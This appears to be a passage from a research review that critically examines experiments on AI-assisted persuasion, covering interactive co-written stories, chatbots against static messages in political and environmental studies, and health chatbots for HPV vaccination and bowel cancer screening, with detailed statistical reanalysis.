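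Some of the As-If Machine results give weak evidence about which parts of the experience matter. The amount of AI text that people accepted had no detectable relationship with closeness or attitudes, and their earlier opinion of AI had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect. Feeling in control of the story was unrelated to attitudes and only weakly related to closeness. This gives little support to the idea that interactive stories work by giving people a sense of control, though none of these factors was randomly assigned.

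Participants' comments show that personalisation can also go wrong. Unwanted suggestions were the most common complaint in the first experiment, and one person in the second received a suggestion about a phone call to an aunt who had died. Many found the 14-month wait effective because it was so specific, while others rejected it as unrealistic. An author can test a fixed story and remove implausible details, but participants writing their own stories can make a reasonable detail absurd, for example by pairing a 14-month wait with a life-threatening emergency.

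### Why attitudes changed more on satellites

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's views on science funding were already more settled. In the two years to September 2026, 493 US news stories in a large archive mentioned science funding, compared with 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. In the comparison groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellites. Participants in the first experiment were about twice as likely to mention an existing view in their comments (13.7% versus 6.5%).

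Another possibility is that the first experiment measured attitudes poorly. It averaged two answers, one about the benefits of science over the past decade and one about the federal budget, and the budget answers had an SD larger than their average. Random variation makes an effect look smaller when it is expressed in SDs. It could also explain why closeness predicted attitudes less strongly in the first experiment (a slope of 0.41 against 0.62), which the researchers cite as evidence of settled views. But a noisier measure would not make ideology a better predictor, so differences in how settled people's views were probably played some part.

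The researchers found no sign that a better interface or different participants explained the gap between the experiments. The cancer story was more moving than the NATO scenario, and they estimated that this difference could account for up to a fifth of the gap in the comparison with static stories. It cannot explain the gap in the comparison with unrelated co-writing.

### People who knew less about the issue

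Before the task, participants rated their familiarity with the issue from 1 to 7. The table shows the advantage of co-writing, in SDs, separately for those who answered 1 or 2 and those who answered 3 or more.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding, less familiar | Science funding, more familiar | Satellites, less familiar | Satellites, more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against static story | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
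| Closeness, against unrelated co-writing | 1.09 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Attitudes, against static story | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated co-writing | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The estimates are larger among less familiar people in every row, but the difference between the groups is not always reliable. In the satellite experiment, the preregistered tests supported a difference only in the comparisons with unrelated co-writing. In the science experiment, the p-value for the difference in attitude effects, calculated from the published intervals, is about 0.04 against the static story and about 0.14 against unrelated co-writing. If the less familiar group also includes people who answered 3, neither difference is significant.

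The researchers also analysed familiarity using the whole scale instead of a cutoff. After correction for multiple tests, greater familiarity predicted a smaller effect only for closeness compared with unrelated co-writing, in both experiments. The evidence that co-writing changes the policy views of uninformed people more than those of informed people is therefore only suggestive.

Even the reliable result may have little to do with co-writing. The static story's effect on closeness is the second row of the table minus the first. On satellites, this was about 0.82 SD among less familiar people and 0.25 SD among the others, so the NATO scenario also worked much better on people who knew little. They had more to learn from either version. Several co-writers said they had never realised how much they relied on satellites, but people could also learn that from a clear page of facts.

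Familiarity is also different from baseline attitude, since someone can know a lot about science funding and still oppose it. The researchers asked about closeness and policy only after the task, so the experiments cannot show whether supporters or opponents responded more.

### Closeness and absorption in the story

The As-If Machine's designers based it on the theory of narrative transportation, but their results fit better with the explanation that the stories made the issue seem relevant to people's own lives.

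In a combined analysis of both experiments, which compared co-writing with the static stories, indirect paths accounted for 59% of the effect on attitudes. The path through closeness alone contributed 0.15 SD, and the path through closeness and then transportation contributed 0.05 SD. The path through transportation alone made no detectable contribution. In the first experiment, people found the cancer story more emotionally affecting than their own (4.57 against 4.02 out of 7), yet it did not produce more supportive attitudes. This agrees with Oschatz and Marker's finding that transportation explained little of the advantage of stories over facts.

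The analysis assumes that closeness comes before transportation. Adjusting for closeness removed the system's effect on transportation, while adjusting for transportation left most of its effect on closeness, which is consistent with closeness coming first. But participants answered both sets of questions in the same survey, and Ashkinaze and colleagues call the model descriptive, not causal. A model that assumes no order between the two fits the data equally well, and in that model closeness also accounted for more of the effect than transportation did.

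The wording of the questions gives closeness an advantage over transportation in any such comparison. The closeness and attitude questions are both about the issue, while the transportation questions are about the story, such as whether it affected the reader emotionally. Unsurprisingly, people who say satellite security is relevant to their lives also rate it as personally important a few questions later.

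The comparison with unrelated co-writing in the science experiment shows how far this kind of analysis can mislead. Co-writing raised closeness by 0.80 SD, and each SD of closeness went with attitudes that were 0.41 SD more supportive, so the effect through closeness should be about 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33. But the total effect on attitudes was only 0.10. To make the sum work, the remaining direct effect has to be negative:

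total effect = effect through closeness + direct effect

0.10 = 0.33 − 0.23

One interpretation is that writing the story did have a harmful side effect. About 13% of the substantive complaints in that experiment came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. The other is that the slope of 0.41 greatly overstates how much closeness affects attitudes, because people who already support science also tend to feel close to it. If the true slope were about 0.12, the effect through closeness would be 0.10, and the adjustment could produce the negative figure without any harmful side effect, as in the invented example about liking the whale.

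The researchers tested how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to eliminate the estimated effect through closeness. In the science experiment, it would have to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and attitudes that the model leaves unexplained. For satellites, the correlation would have to be 0.56 in the comparison with the static story and 0.62 in the comparison with unrelated co-writing. The satellite result is therefore harder to dismiss, although general concern about security or a habit of giving high ratings could produce part of that correlation.

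### A text game about stigmatised jobs

Participants experience the As-If Machine's scenarios as themselves, but according to the University of Michigan's account, an early aim was to build empathy for people whose lives are very different from the user's. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Day in Their Shoes* with interactive fiction, a text game in which the player's decisions shape the story.

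The As-If Machine study randomly assigned 100 people in China, with an average age of 25.5, to spend a simulated day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver, with 25 people in each role. GPT-4o described a problem, such as a hungry child crying while the caregiver cooks breakfast, and offered several responses. Players could choose one or type their own, and the model then described the consequences and moved on to the next problem. The day included difficulties at home and other people's prejudice against the job. It ended with a summary that stressed how demanding the work is.

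The table shows average answers on a seven-point scale before and after the game. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Job | Knowledge of the job | Awareness of its stress and risks | Perceived value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | 2.21 to 3.73 | 2.40 to 3.78 | 2.80 to 3.76 |
| Janitor | 2.69 to 4.36 | 2.83 to 4.42 | 2.36 to 3.86 |
| Police officer | 3.05 to 4.37 | 3.98 to 4.95 | 5.00 to 5.24 (n.s.) |
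| Firefighter | 2.56 to 4.19 | 3.94 to 4.46 | 4.20 to 4.78 (n.s.) |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the game can reduce stigma, but seven of the ten questions on their scale measure how familiar people are with the job or how well they understand it. A person can know what janitors do and still look down on them. Answers to the two questions about the job's value, which come closest to measuring stigma, did improve for the two jobs that started lowest. The researchers measured empathy, distress and felt closeness to the workers only after the game, so the high scores cannot show a change.

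All four groups played the game and differed only in the job. No group read a static account of the same day or went without a message. As in the whale study, some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The closing summary, in which the researchers said they hoped players now felt more empathy, may also have contributed.

A follow-up could pair each player with someone who reads a transcript of that player's game. Both would read the same text, so comparing them would show whether making the decisions has any effect beyond reading about them.

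## The same arguments as an essay, a single message or a conversation

A fair test of conversation uses the same arguments in the static text and the chatbot. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the arguments more strictly than OceanChat or the whale study did. The researchers wrote five arguments for each of two topics, recycling and public transport, and paired each argument with a fact, such as the energy saved by recycling aluminium (up to 95%).

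The 43 participants, mostly young adults recruited around the University of British Columbia, each received one topic in one of three formats. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the text for all three. Fourteen participants read an essay, 14 talked with a persuasive chatbot that had no persona, and 15 played a text game with a story. In the public transport game, for example, the player was Alex, who had six days to win over a city before a transport vote. During the chats and games, a second model tracked which of five facts had come up, and the "End Session" button stayed inactive until all five had.

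| Result | Essay | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Said they believed more strongly that the behaviour helps | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Said their intention to act had grown | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| How much they felt they had learned (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Correct quiz answers 24 hours later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

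The chat raised perceived importance significantly more than the essay (p = 0.012) and the game (p = 0.002). Belief, intention and quiz scores did not differ significantly between formats. Game players scored higher on the quiz than essay readers, despite feeling they had learned less, but this is only suggestive because the difference was not significant. None of the groups remembered much. Guessing among the four numbers offered for each question would give an average of 1.25 correct answers.

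The three groups had the same facts but spent very different amounts of time with them. Chats averaged almost 10 minutes and games 13 minutes, while essay readers could leave after either one minute or three (the paper gives both figures). The chatbot also presented one fact at a time and waited for a reply, which makes skimming harder. The chatbot's advantage in importance could come entirely from this extra time and attention rather than from replies tailored to the person.

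The game's weak results are a reason for caution about putting facts into an interactive story. Seven players complained that the game was unrealistic, compared with four chat users and no essay readers. Some said their choices worked out too smoothly. Players also heard the facts from invented townspeople, so they may have taken the facts for part of the fiction. Some users of the As-If Machine made the same complaint.

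### What 43 people can show

Of the 14 chat users, 11 reported an increase in importance, compared with 4 of the 14 essay readers. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that difference, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 13 to 72 percentage points. If one more essay reader had reported an increase, the p-value would have been 0.054.

The equal figures for intention are even less informative. Four people in each group said their intention had grown, but the interval around that zero difference extends about 31 percentage points in either direction. With 14 people per group, a difference must be at least about 1.1 SD for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and typical effects in this field are several times smaller.

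The questions were also weak measures of change. Alavi and colleagues asked people to rate the topic's importance before the session, but afterwards asked whether its importance to them had changed instead of repeating the rating. Someone who enjoyed the chat might overstate its influence. Most participants already recycled or used public transport often, so their intentions could not increase much.

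### One message against six turns of conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. It consisted of two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the position each participant had just expressed, and participants with neutral views also received a persuasive message.

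One group read a generic message and a second read one tailored to their demographics and politics. A third group had six turns of direct argument with the AI. A fourth had six turns of motivational interviewing, a counselling technique. In that group, the AI asked questions and was told not to introduce its own arguments. The comparison groups read or chatted about board games.

The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects, although the researchers had predicted that each format in this list would be more persuasive than the one before. Attitudes in the treatment groups typically moved 2.5 to 4 points out of 100 more than in the comparison groups. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest treatment and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. In the whale study, too, asking good questions was not enough to persuade people.

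The tailored message is the better comparison for the direct argument, because the AI had the participant's background details in both. Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise each text in one sentence, then compared the summaries to check that the formats made similar arguments. This shows that the main point was the same, but not that people received the same number of facts.

With about 310 people per format, each experiment could reliably detect differences between formats of more than about 1.5 points. The results therefore rule out a large benefit from six turns of conversation on these topics, though a small benefit is still possible.

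In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) made a similar comparison in Hebrew. In their main experiment, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. Fifty then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on the messaging app Telegram, and another 50 read a paragraph written by the bot on each question. The remaining 100 did the same with human partners or human-written paragraphs.

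People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. No group answered the questions twice without a message in between, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. The percentages also include changes away from the bot's position.

The data are too imprecise to be strong evidence that the two formats are equally persuasive, although Havin and Kleinman interpret them that way. Even if the five answers from each person were unrelated, the interval for the bot's 0.8-point difference would run from about −6 to 8 points. That range includes the possibility that the conversation changed 40% more answers than the paragraphs did.

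### A clear lead over a 200-word message

The strongest evidence that conversation persuades more than static text comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In two of them, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an OpenAI model, while others discussed the issue with the same model. Across all three experiments, persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

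With GPT-4o, the conversation moved attitudes 2.94 points further than the message on a scale from 0 to 100, making it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52% (p < 0.001 for both). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

The result seems to contradict Argyle and colleagues' findings, but the two could be compatible if conversation multiplies the effect of an argument instead of adding a fixed amount. Argyle's messages moved people by only about 3 points. A 41% advantage would therefore be 1.2 points, which is below what those experiments could reliably detect, and a 52% advantage would be 1.6 points, which is borderline. The experiments are still evidence against a fixed advantage of 3 points on every topic.

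### Environmental messages, with real and simulated people

The closest comparison to OceanChat is the follow-up by Doudkin and colleagues, which compared static statements with five rounds of conversation with a standard or personalised chatbot. The personalised chatbot used its first two rounds to ask about details such as age, hobbies and location, then asked what was stopping the person from living more sustainably. The static statements used the same persuasion strategies as the chatbots, which made them a stronger comparison than a neutral page would have been.

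The abstract gives the number of participants as 3,200, but the three groups it lists have 1,200 each, which adds up to 3,600. The first group was real people, the second was language models given those people's profiles, and the third was models given invented profiles. The table shows how far each group's intentions moved, averaged over all the formats and rescaled to 0–100.

| Participants | Change in intentions |
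|---|---|
| Real people | 0.7 |
| Models with real people's profiles | 10.7 |
| Models with invented profiles | 18.7 |

Even the models' reports of past plastic use changed by 17 to 21 points, while real people's reports stayed the same.

In the analysis of real people alone, the formats barely differed. One exception was green consumption, which the standard chatbot raised by 0.066 points more than the static statements did (p = 0.034). The personalised chatbot did not do significantly better than the statements. The standard chatbot's advantage is close to OceanChat's non-significant gain on a similar measure, but this was one of many tests and the result could easily be due to chance.

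Mixing real and simulated participants can also produce misleading results. In a regression that pooled all three groups, the personalised chatbot appeared to lower intentions significantly, but about two thirds of the participants were language models, and the real people showed no such effect.

### Why the results differ

The five studies compared different things under the same headings of "static" and "conversation".

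| Study | Static version | Conversation | Conversation compared with static text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alavi and colleagues | Essay with the same five facts | About 10 minutes | More people reported a rise in importance, but not in intention |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic or tailored message | Six turns | No reliable difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | Open-ended, on Telegram | No reliable difference |
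| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 200-word message | Seven turns, nine minutes | 2.94 and 3.60 points more persuasive |
| Doudkin and colleagues | Statement using the same strategy | Five rounds | Almost no difference |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The model used, the conversation design and the topic together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, but none had a consistently significant effect by itself, so it is hard to separate the possible causes. Because there were so few studies, a combination of several factors can fit the results well partly by chance.

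Stronger models might explain the conversation's lead, since Argyle and colleagues and Havin and Kleinman used the older GPT-4. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by about 3 points in persuasiveness. But stronger models also write better static messages, so they explain the lead only if they improve conversations more. There is little evidence that they do. The lead was slightly larger with GPT-4.5 than with GPT-4o, but those comparisons came from separate experiments with different sets of issues.

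The topic probably matters more. Immigration and schools are among the most divisive issues in American politics, while the British experiments covered 707 issues, many of which participants had probably thought about less. Doudkin's participants already rated their intentions at about 70 out of 100, which left less room for any format to raise them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a policy and by 3.7 points among those who were fairly supportive. The researchers note that this gap may be partly because supporters had limited room to become more supportive.

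Tailoring the static message to a profile of the reader seems to make little difference. Argyle and colleagues found no reliable gain from it. In the British experiments, giving the model personal information raised the persuasiveness of conversations by only 0.43 points on average. In one version, this information included the participant's own explanation of their view. The small gain doesn't show that answering objections is useless, because the model could respond to objections as people raised them even without this information.

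AI wrote the static text in at least four of the five studies, so poor human writing cannot explain why conversation was more persuasive in the studies where it was. Alavi and colleagues drew each reader's essay from a set of 20, so a single badly written essay does not explain their result either.

### How much of the lead comes from extra information

The British conversations probably contained far more material than the 200-word messages. This may be the main reason they were more persuasive, and it has little to do with interactivity, since a longer text could provide the same information.

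Several results support this explanation. The researchers gave the AI one of eight instructions at random, and the most successful was to present many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. No other strategy, including telling personal stories, gained more than 1.37 points over the simple instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all versions of the AI, and 75% among the models that companies had trained for general use.

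A rough calculation suggests that the number of claims may not fully explain why GPT-4o's conversations outperformed its static messages by 2.94 points. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, these would add about 1.7 points even if the static message had contained none, which is a little over half of the lead. However, that average includes many weaker models. GPT-4o's conversations could have contained about ten more claims than its messages, which would be enough to account for the whole lead.

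The slope of 0.30 is also only an association, since the instruction to use facts could have changed the AI's tone and structure too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a more direct test, which limited an AI to the reply length and speed of champion debaters. It wrote about 51 words per reply and took about 92 seconds each time. Without these limits, the AI in an earlier experiment had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly.

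Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made it 4.2 points less persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5), although people talked with it for about as many turns. With these limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its methods. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the loss could partly reflect people's impatience with slow replies.

The restricted AI still moved people by almost 10 points, about 70% of what the unrestricted one achieved, with roughly a sixth of the words. This suggests that extra information brings diminishing returns, or that the exchange itself contributes to persuasion. The restricted conversation was about 330 words in total, not much longer than the 200-word messages in the earlier British experiments, which moved people by about 7 points. But the models and issues were different, so the comparison is only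 suggestive.

Researchers could settle the question by giving a third group a page containing every claim from another person's conversation. If that page worked as well as the conversation, the conversation's advantage over static text would come from the information. None of the large experiments included such a page. Altay and colleagues came close by testing a list of rebuttals, but their chatbot gave only prepared answers.

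Writers can also check a fixed page in advance, an advantage that persuasion scores do not measure. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

More information may not lead to more action, however. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the first of two experiments, telling the models to use information raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions. But the increase in signatures was about the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, using information raised signing the least of the eight strategies tested, by 16.2 points. Helping people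 plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Every persuasive message in those experiments was a conversation, so they do not show whether a static appeal would have collected as many signatures. They do suggest that having fewer facts than a printed page could hurt a whale character less when it asks people to do something than when it tries to change their opinion. The character might gain more from helping someone decide where to buy refills that week than from adding another statistic about plastic.

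## Health trials: chatbots against leaflets and single messages

Health researchers have tested chatbots that promote vaccines and cancer tests. These chatbots write like an ordinary AI assistant and, unlike story characters, have no face, voice or life story. The trials matter here because they use stronger comparisons than most. Two of them compared chatbots with professionally written information, whereas the whale study had no static text. Two trials also followed up days or weeks after parents first used the chatbot to check whether they had acted.

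### Official health material against two chatbots

In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child was old enough for the vaccine but had not had it, as far as the parent knew. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100.

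About a week after this first survey, one group of parents received no message. A second group read 589 to 680 words of official material from their own country's health agency, which stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers told the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One of these groups used a default chatbot, which wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points. The other used a conversational chatbot, which kept to a chatty tone and three sentences per message, because earlier studies had linked informal cues to trust and engagement.

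The table shows how much higher each group's intention was than the no-message group's, in points out of 100, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures come from the trial's full manuscript, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*.

| Time of survey | Official material | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 13.48 (9.18 to 17.77) | 12.13 (7.56 to 16.70) | 8.42 (4.31 to 12.53) |
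| 15 days later | 6.10 (2.35 to 9.84) | 3.28 (−0.35 to 6.91) | 3.82 (0.31 to 7.33) |
| 45 days later | 5.88 (2.09 to 9.67) | 3.71 (−0.05 to 7.46) | 2.96 (−0.66 to 6.58) |

Neither chatbot was more persuasive than the official material. Immediately afterwards, the default chatbot was 1.35 points behind, which could easily be due to chance. The conversational chatbot was 5.05 points behind (interval 0.69 to 9.41), so it probably was less persuasive. Its tone may not be the reason, because it also wrote less, averaging 373 words per conversation compared with the default chatbot's 821. The difference between the two chatbots could also be due to chance (p of about 0.1, estimated from the published intervals).

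This result counts against the main argument for interactivity. Both chatbots had information about what was holding the parent back, which the official page lacked. Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the page and spent over a minute longer with it, yet it raised their intentions no more than the page did.

The immediate effects of 0.53, 0.48 and 0.33 SD look large next to those of stories, partly because the comparison group received nothing. Another reason is that Sehgal and colleagues divided by the standard deviation that remained after adjusting for earlier answers, about 25 points. Dividing by the original standard deviation of 34 points gives about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.25 SD.

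### Six weeks later

All three effects shrank by more than half within 15 days and then changed little. At 45 days, only the official material did significantly better than no message, and the researchers concluded that its effect lasted while the chatbots' effects did not. That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason as OceanChat's claim about conversation and static stories. In the direct comparisons at 45 days, the official material led the default chatbot by 2.17 points and the conversational one by 2.92, but neither lead was significant.

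The data make a large, lasting advantage for the chatbots unlikely. The interval for the default chatbot runs from about 6 points below the official material to 2 points above it.

No message had a detectable effect on reported vaccination. By day 45, 82 parents said their child had received the vaccine. Compared with no message, the odds of vaccination (the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it did not) were 1.57 times as high with the official material, 1.72 times with the default chatbot and 1.14 times with the conversational one. All three intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The default chatbot's interval runs from 0.89 to 3.31, so it could have doubled the odds of vaccination or had no effect. The trial recruited about 324 parents per group, short of its target of 431.

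The trial included two small tests of observed behaviour. Parents could donate part of their payment to an immunisation charity, and American parents could click a link to book a vaccination at a pharmacy. The messages had no detectable effect on donations. Clicks were too rare to compare, and nobody who had read the official material clicked.

### Three compulsory minutes

The researchers made parents keep the official material open for three minutes. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would choose to spend that long on it. If half of them closed the page immediately and learned nothing, the material's average effect would fall from 13.5 points to about 6.7, and a chatbot that held everyone's attention would do better.

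The trial gives little reason to expect chatbots to hold everyone's attention. About 12% of the parents who opened the survey in the chatbot groups left before answering the main question, compared with 3% in the official material group. Some may have left because typing replies takes effort, or because they didn't want to discuss the subject with an AI. Dropout is unlikely to have hidden an advantage for the chatbots, because the parents who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines to begin with.

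To find out which format works better in ordinary use, researchers could send parents a link to one or the other, let them leave whenever they like, and include everyone in the results, even those who never open the link.

### A single AI message against a chatbot

The HPV trial had no static message written by AI. Several of the same researchers included one in a trial on bowel cancer screening, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025). The analysis covered 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who said they had never had a screening test or weren't sure whether they had.

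One group read an unrelated story about a cat and a dog in a storm. A second read an expert-written page for patients from the medical journal *JAMA*. A third read a single persuasive message that GPT-4.1 had written for them, and a fourth talked with GPT-4.1. Each of the three texts was meant to be 642 words long, and everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

In both AI groups, the model received the person's age, gender, education, politics, type of community, health and date of last doctor's visit. For example, the message for a 48-year-old conservative man in a suburb presented screening as self-reliance and duty to his family.

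The researchers told the chatbot to use motivational interviewing, the counselling technique that did poorly in Argyle and colleagues' political experiments. The AI in those experiments was not supposed to introduce its own arguments, whereas the health chatbot taught the person something in about 65% of its turns.

The table shows how far each message raised intentions compared with the unrelated story, in points out of 100.

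| Intention within 12 months | Expert text | Single AI message | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test | 7.54 | 12.87 | 13.75 |
| Colonoscopy | 5.33 | 5.86 | 4.55 |

Both AI formats did significantly better than the expert text for the stool test, which people can do at home, but neither did better for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI persuades best when a decision is unfamiliar and easy to carry out.

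Another possibility is that a chatbot that honestly answers questions about what a test involves may raise the intention to take one test partly at the expense of the other. In one published conversation, a participant asked how long a test would take, and the chatbot explained that a colonoscopy requires a day of preparation and someone to drive the patient home. The participant then ruled out a colonoscopy and preferred the stool test.

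The AI's advantage over the expert text may also have little to do with AI. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to persuade, whereas the expert page describes the tests, including their harms, without favouring any. The official HPV material argued for vaccination, which may be why the chatbots could not beat it. Similarly, a persuasive leaflet by a human writer might have matched the AI messages on stool tests.

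The size of the advantage is also uncertain. By chance, people who read the expert text started with stool-test intentions about 6 points lower than those in the AI groups. When the researchers compared each person's change instead of adjusting for the starting score, the single message's lead over the expert text fell from 5.3 points to 4.2 (p = 0.05).

### Why the chatbot and the single message are not proven equal

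The chatbot and the single message did not differ significantly for either screening test. To check whether they were practically equal, the researchers treated differences smaller than 0.2 SD as negligible, which meant 4.30 points for the stool test and 3.41 for colonoscopy.

They then ran two one-sided tests for each outcome, one to rule out that the chatbot was worse than the single message by the limit or more, and the other to rule out that it was better by that much. To show equivalence, both p-values must be below 0.05, which is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval falling within the limits. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error on its own side.

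| Outcome | Chatbot minus single message | 90% interval | Limits | Difference still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test | 0.88 | −3.05 to 4.82 | −4.30 to 4.30 | Chatbot better by more than 4.30 |
| Colonoscopy | −1.31 | −4.52 to 1.89 | −3.41 to 3.41 | Chatbot worse by more than 3.41 |

Both intervals cross a limit, so the trial does not establish equality for either outcome. The stool-test interval includes a lead of about 3 points, similar to the lead that conversations had over static messages in the British political experiments. The researchers also chose the limits after the trial, which makes the test weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

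The main problem is that the trial, with about 220 people per group, was too small to show whether the two formats were equally good for the stool test. If they were, a trial would need nearly 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing it.

The result is still useful to a health service. Participants spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot, which wrote almost twice as many words as the single message contained, but the trial detected no extra gain.

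### People who did not plan to be screened

Sehgal and colleagues also counted how many people who began at 50 or below ended above 50, meaning that they now thought they were more likely than not to get screened. For the stool test, both AI formats raised the odds of this change more than fivefold compared with the unrelated story, and the expert text raised them 2.5-fold. For colonoscopy, both AI formats raised the odds 4.4-fold. The expert text raised them 2.3-fold, but this increase was not significant.

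Odds ratios this large can exaggerate the effect when few people would have crossed the threshold anyway. The published odds imply that about 7% of the group given the unrelated story crossed it for the stool test, compared with 15% of those who read the expert text and 28% in each AI group. For colonoscopy, the figures were about 3%, 7% and 12%.

The researchers estimate that a single AI message could move 3,200 more people past the threshold for every 10,000 who read it. They apply the colonoscopy odds ratio but assume that 20% would pass the threshold without a message. With the 3% implied by the trial, the gain is closer to 900.

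The chatbot's effect also varied between people. It raised intention to take a stool test by about 3 points among people who had already discussed screening with a doctor, and by 19 points among those who had not. It also worked better on people with less trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, while the single message showed no such pattern. These results suggest that a chatbot conversation may be most useful to people who haven't talked to a health professional, but they are exploratory and come from many tests, and the HPV trial found no reliable differences between types of parent.

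### The same chatbot against different comparators

The next table compares each chatbot with everything its trial offered. The numbers are differences in intention out of 100, immediately after the message.

| Chatbot's target | Against no message or an unrelated story | Against professional text | Against a single AI message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccination (default chatbot) | 12.13 | −1.35 (not significant) | Not tested |
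| Stool test | 13.75 | 6.21 | 0.88 (not significant) |
| Colonoscopy | 4.55 | −0.79 (not significant) | −1.31 (not significant) |

If the chatbots were compared only with the weakest alternative, all three rows would look like successes for conversational AI. One success remains when the comparison is with professional text, and none when it is with a single AI message. The whale study's half-product advantage was over no conversation, so it belongs in the first column of numbers.

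Even a professional leaflet can be a weak comparator if people barely look at it. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* tested brief conversations between American parents and GPT-4 Turbo. Sehgal and colleagues reported that the conversations raised intent to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, but parents also spent much longer on them. The extra time could explain why the chatbot beat official material in this trial but not in the one with a three-minute minimum.

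### Two weeks of access in Chinese schools

A school trial in China produced the clearest evidence that a chatbot can change what parents report doing. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 180 classes in Shanghai and Anhui province two weeks of access to a chatbot about the HPV vaccine. The other half received usual care, meaning any existing local vaccine promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls who had not been vaccinated or booked for vaccination.

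After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group said their daughter had received the vaccine or had an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group. After adjustment, parents in the chatbot group were 3.85 times as likely to report either outcome (interval 2.48 to 5.97). Most of these parents had only booked an appointment. Seventeen girls in the chatbot group had already received the vaccine, compared with one in the usual-care group.

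Differences between the trials may explain why the Chinese result seems to conflict with that of the American-led HPV trial, in which chatbots raised intentions without a detectable effect on vaccination. Only the Chinese trial counted bookings, and the two also differed in the comparator, the period of access, the help offered and the parents who took part.

Usual care was a weak comparator because the researchers gave parents in that group nothing new to read. The chatbot group also received regular reminders to use the chatbot, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. A leaflet with the same reminders might have produced many of the same bookings.

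Parents had longer access to this chatbot than participants had in the other HPV trial, but they did not talk to it for much longer. The typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the same as the compulsory three minutes in the other trial. But parents could choose when to ask questions, return with new ones, and use the answers while arranging an appointment.

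The conversations were also more practical. Parents asked 16,950 questions, most often about safety and side effects, but also about prices, appointments and where to get the vaccine. These details matter where most families pay for the vaccine themselves and the version they prefer is in short supply. About 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the usual-care group, so some of the increase in bookings may have come from doctors' and nurses' advice.

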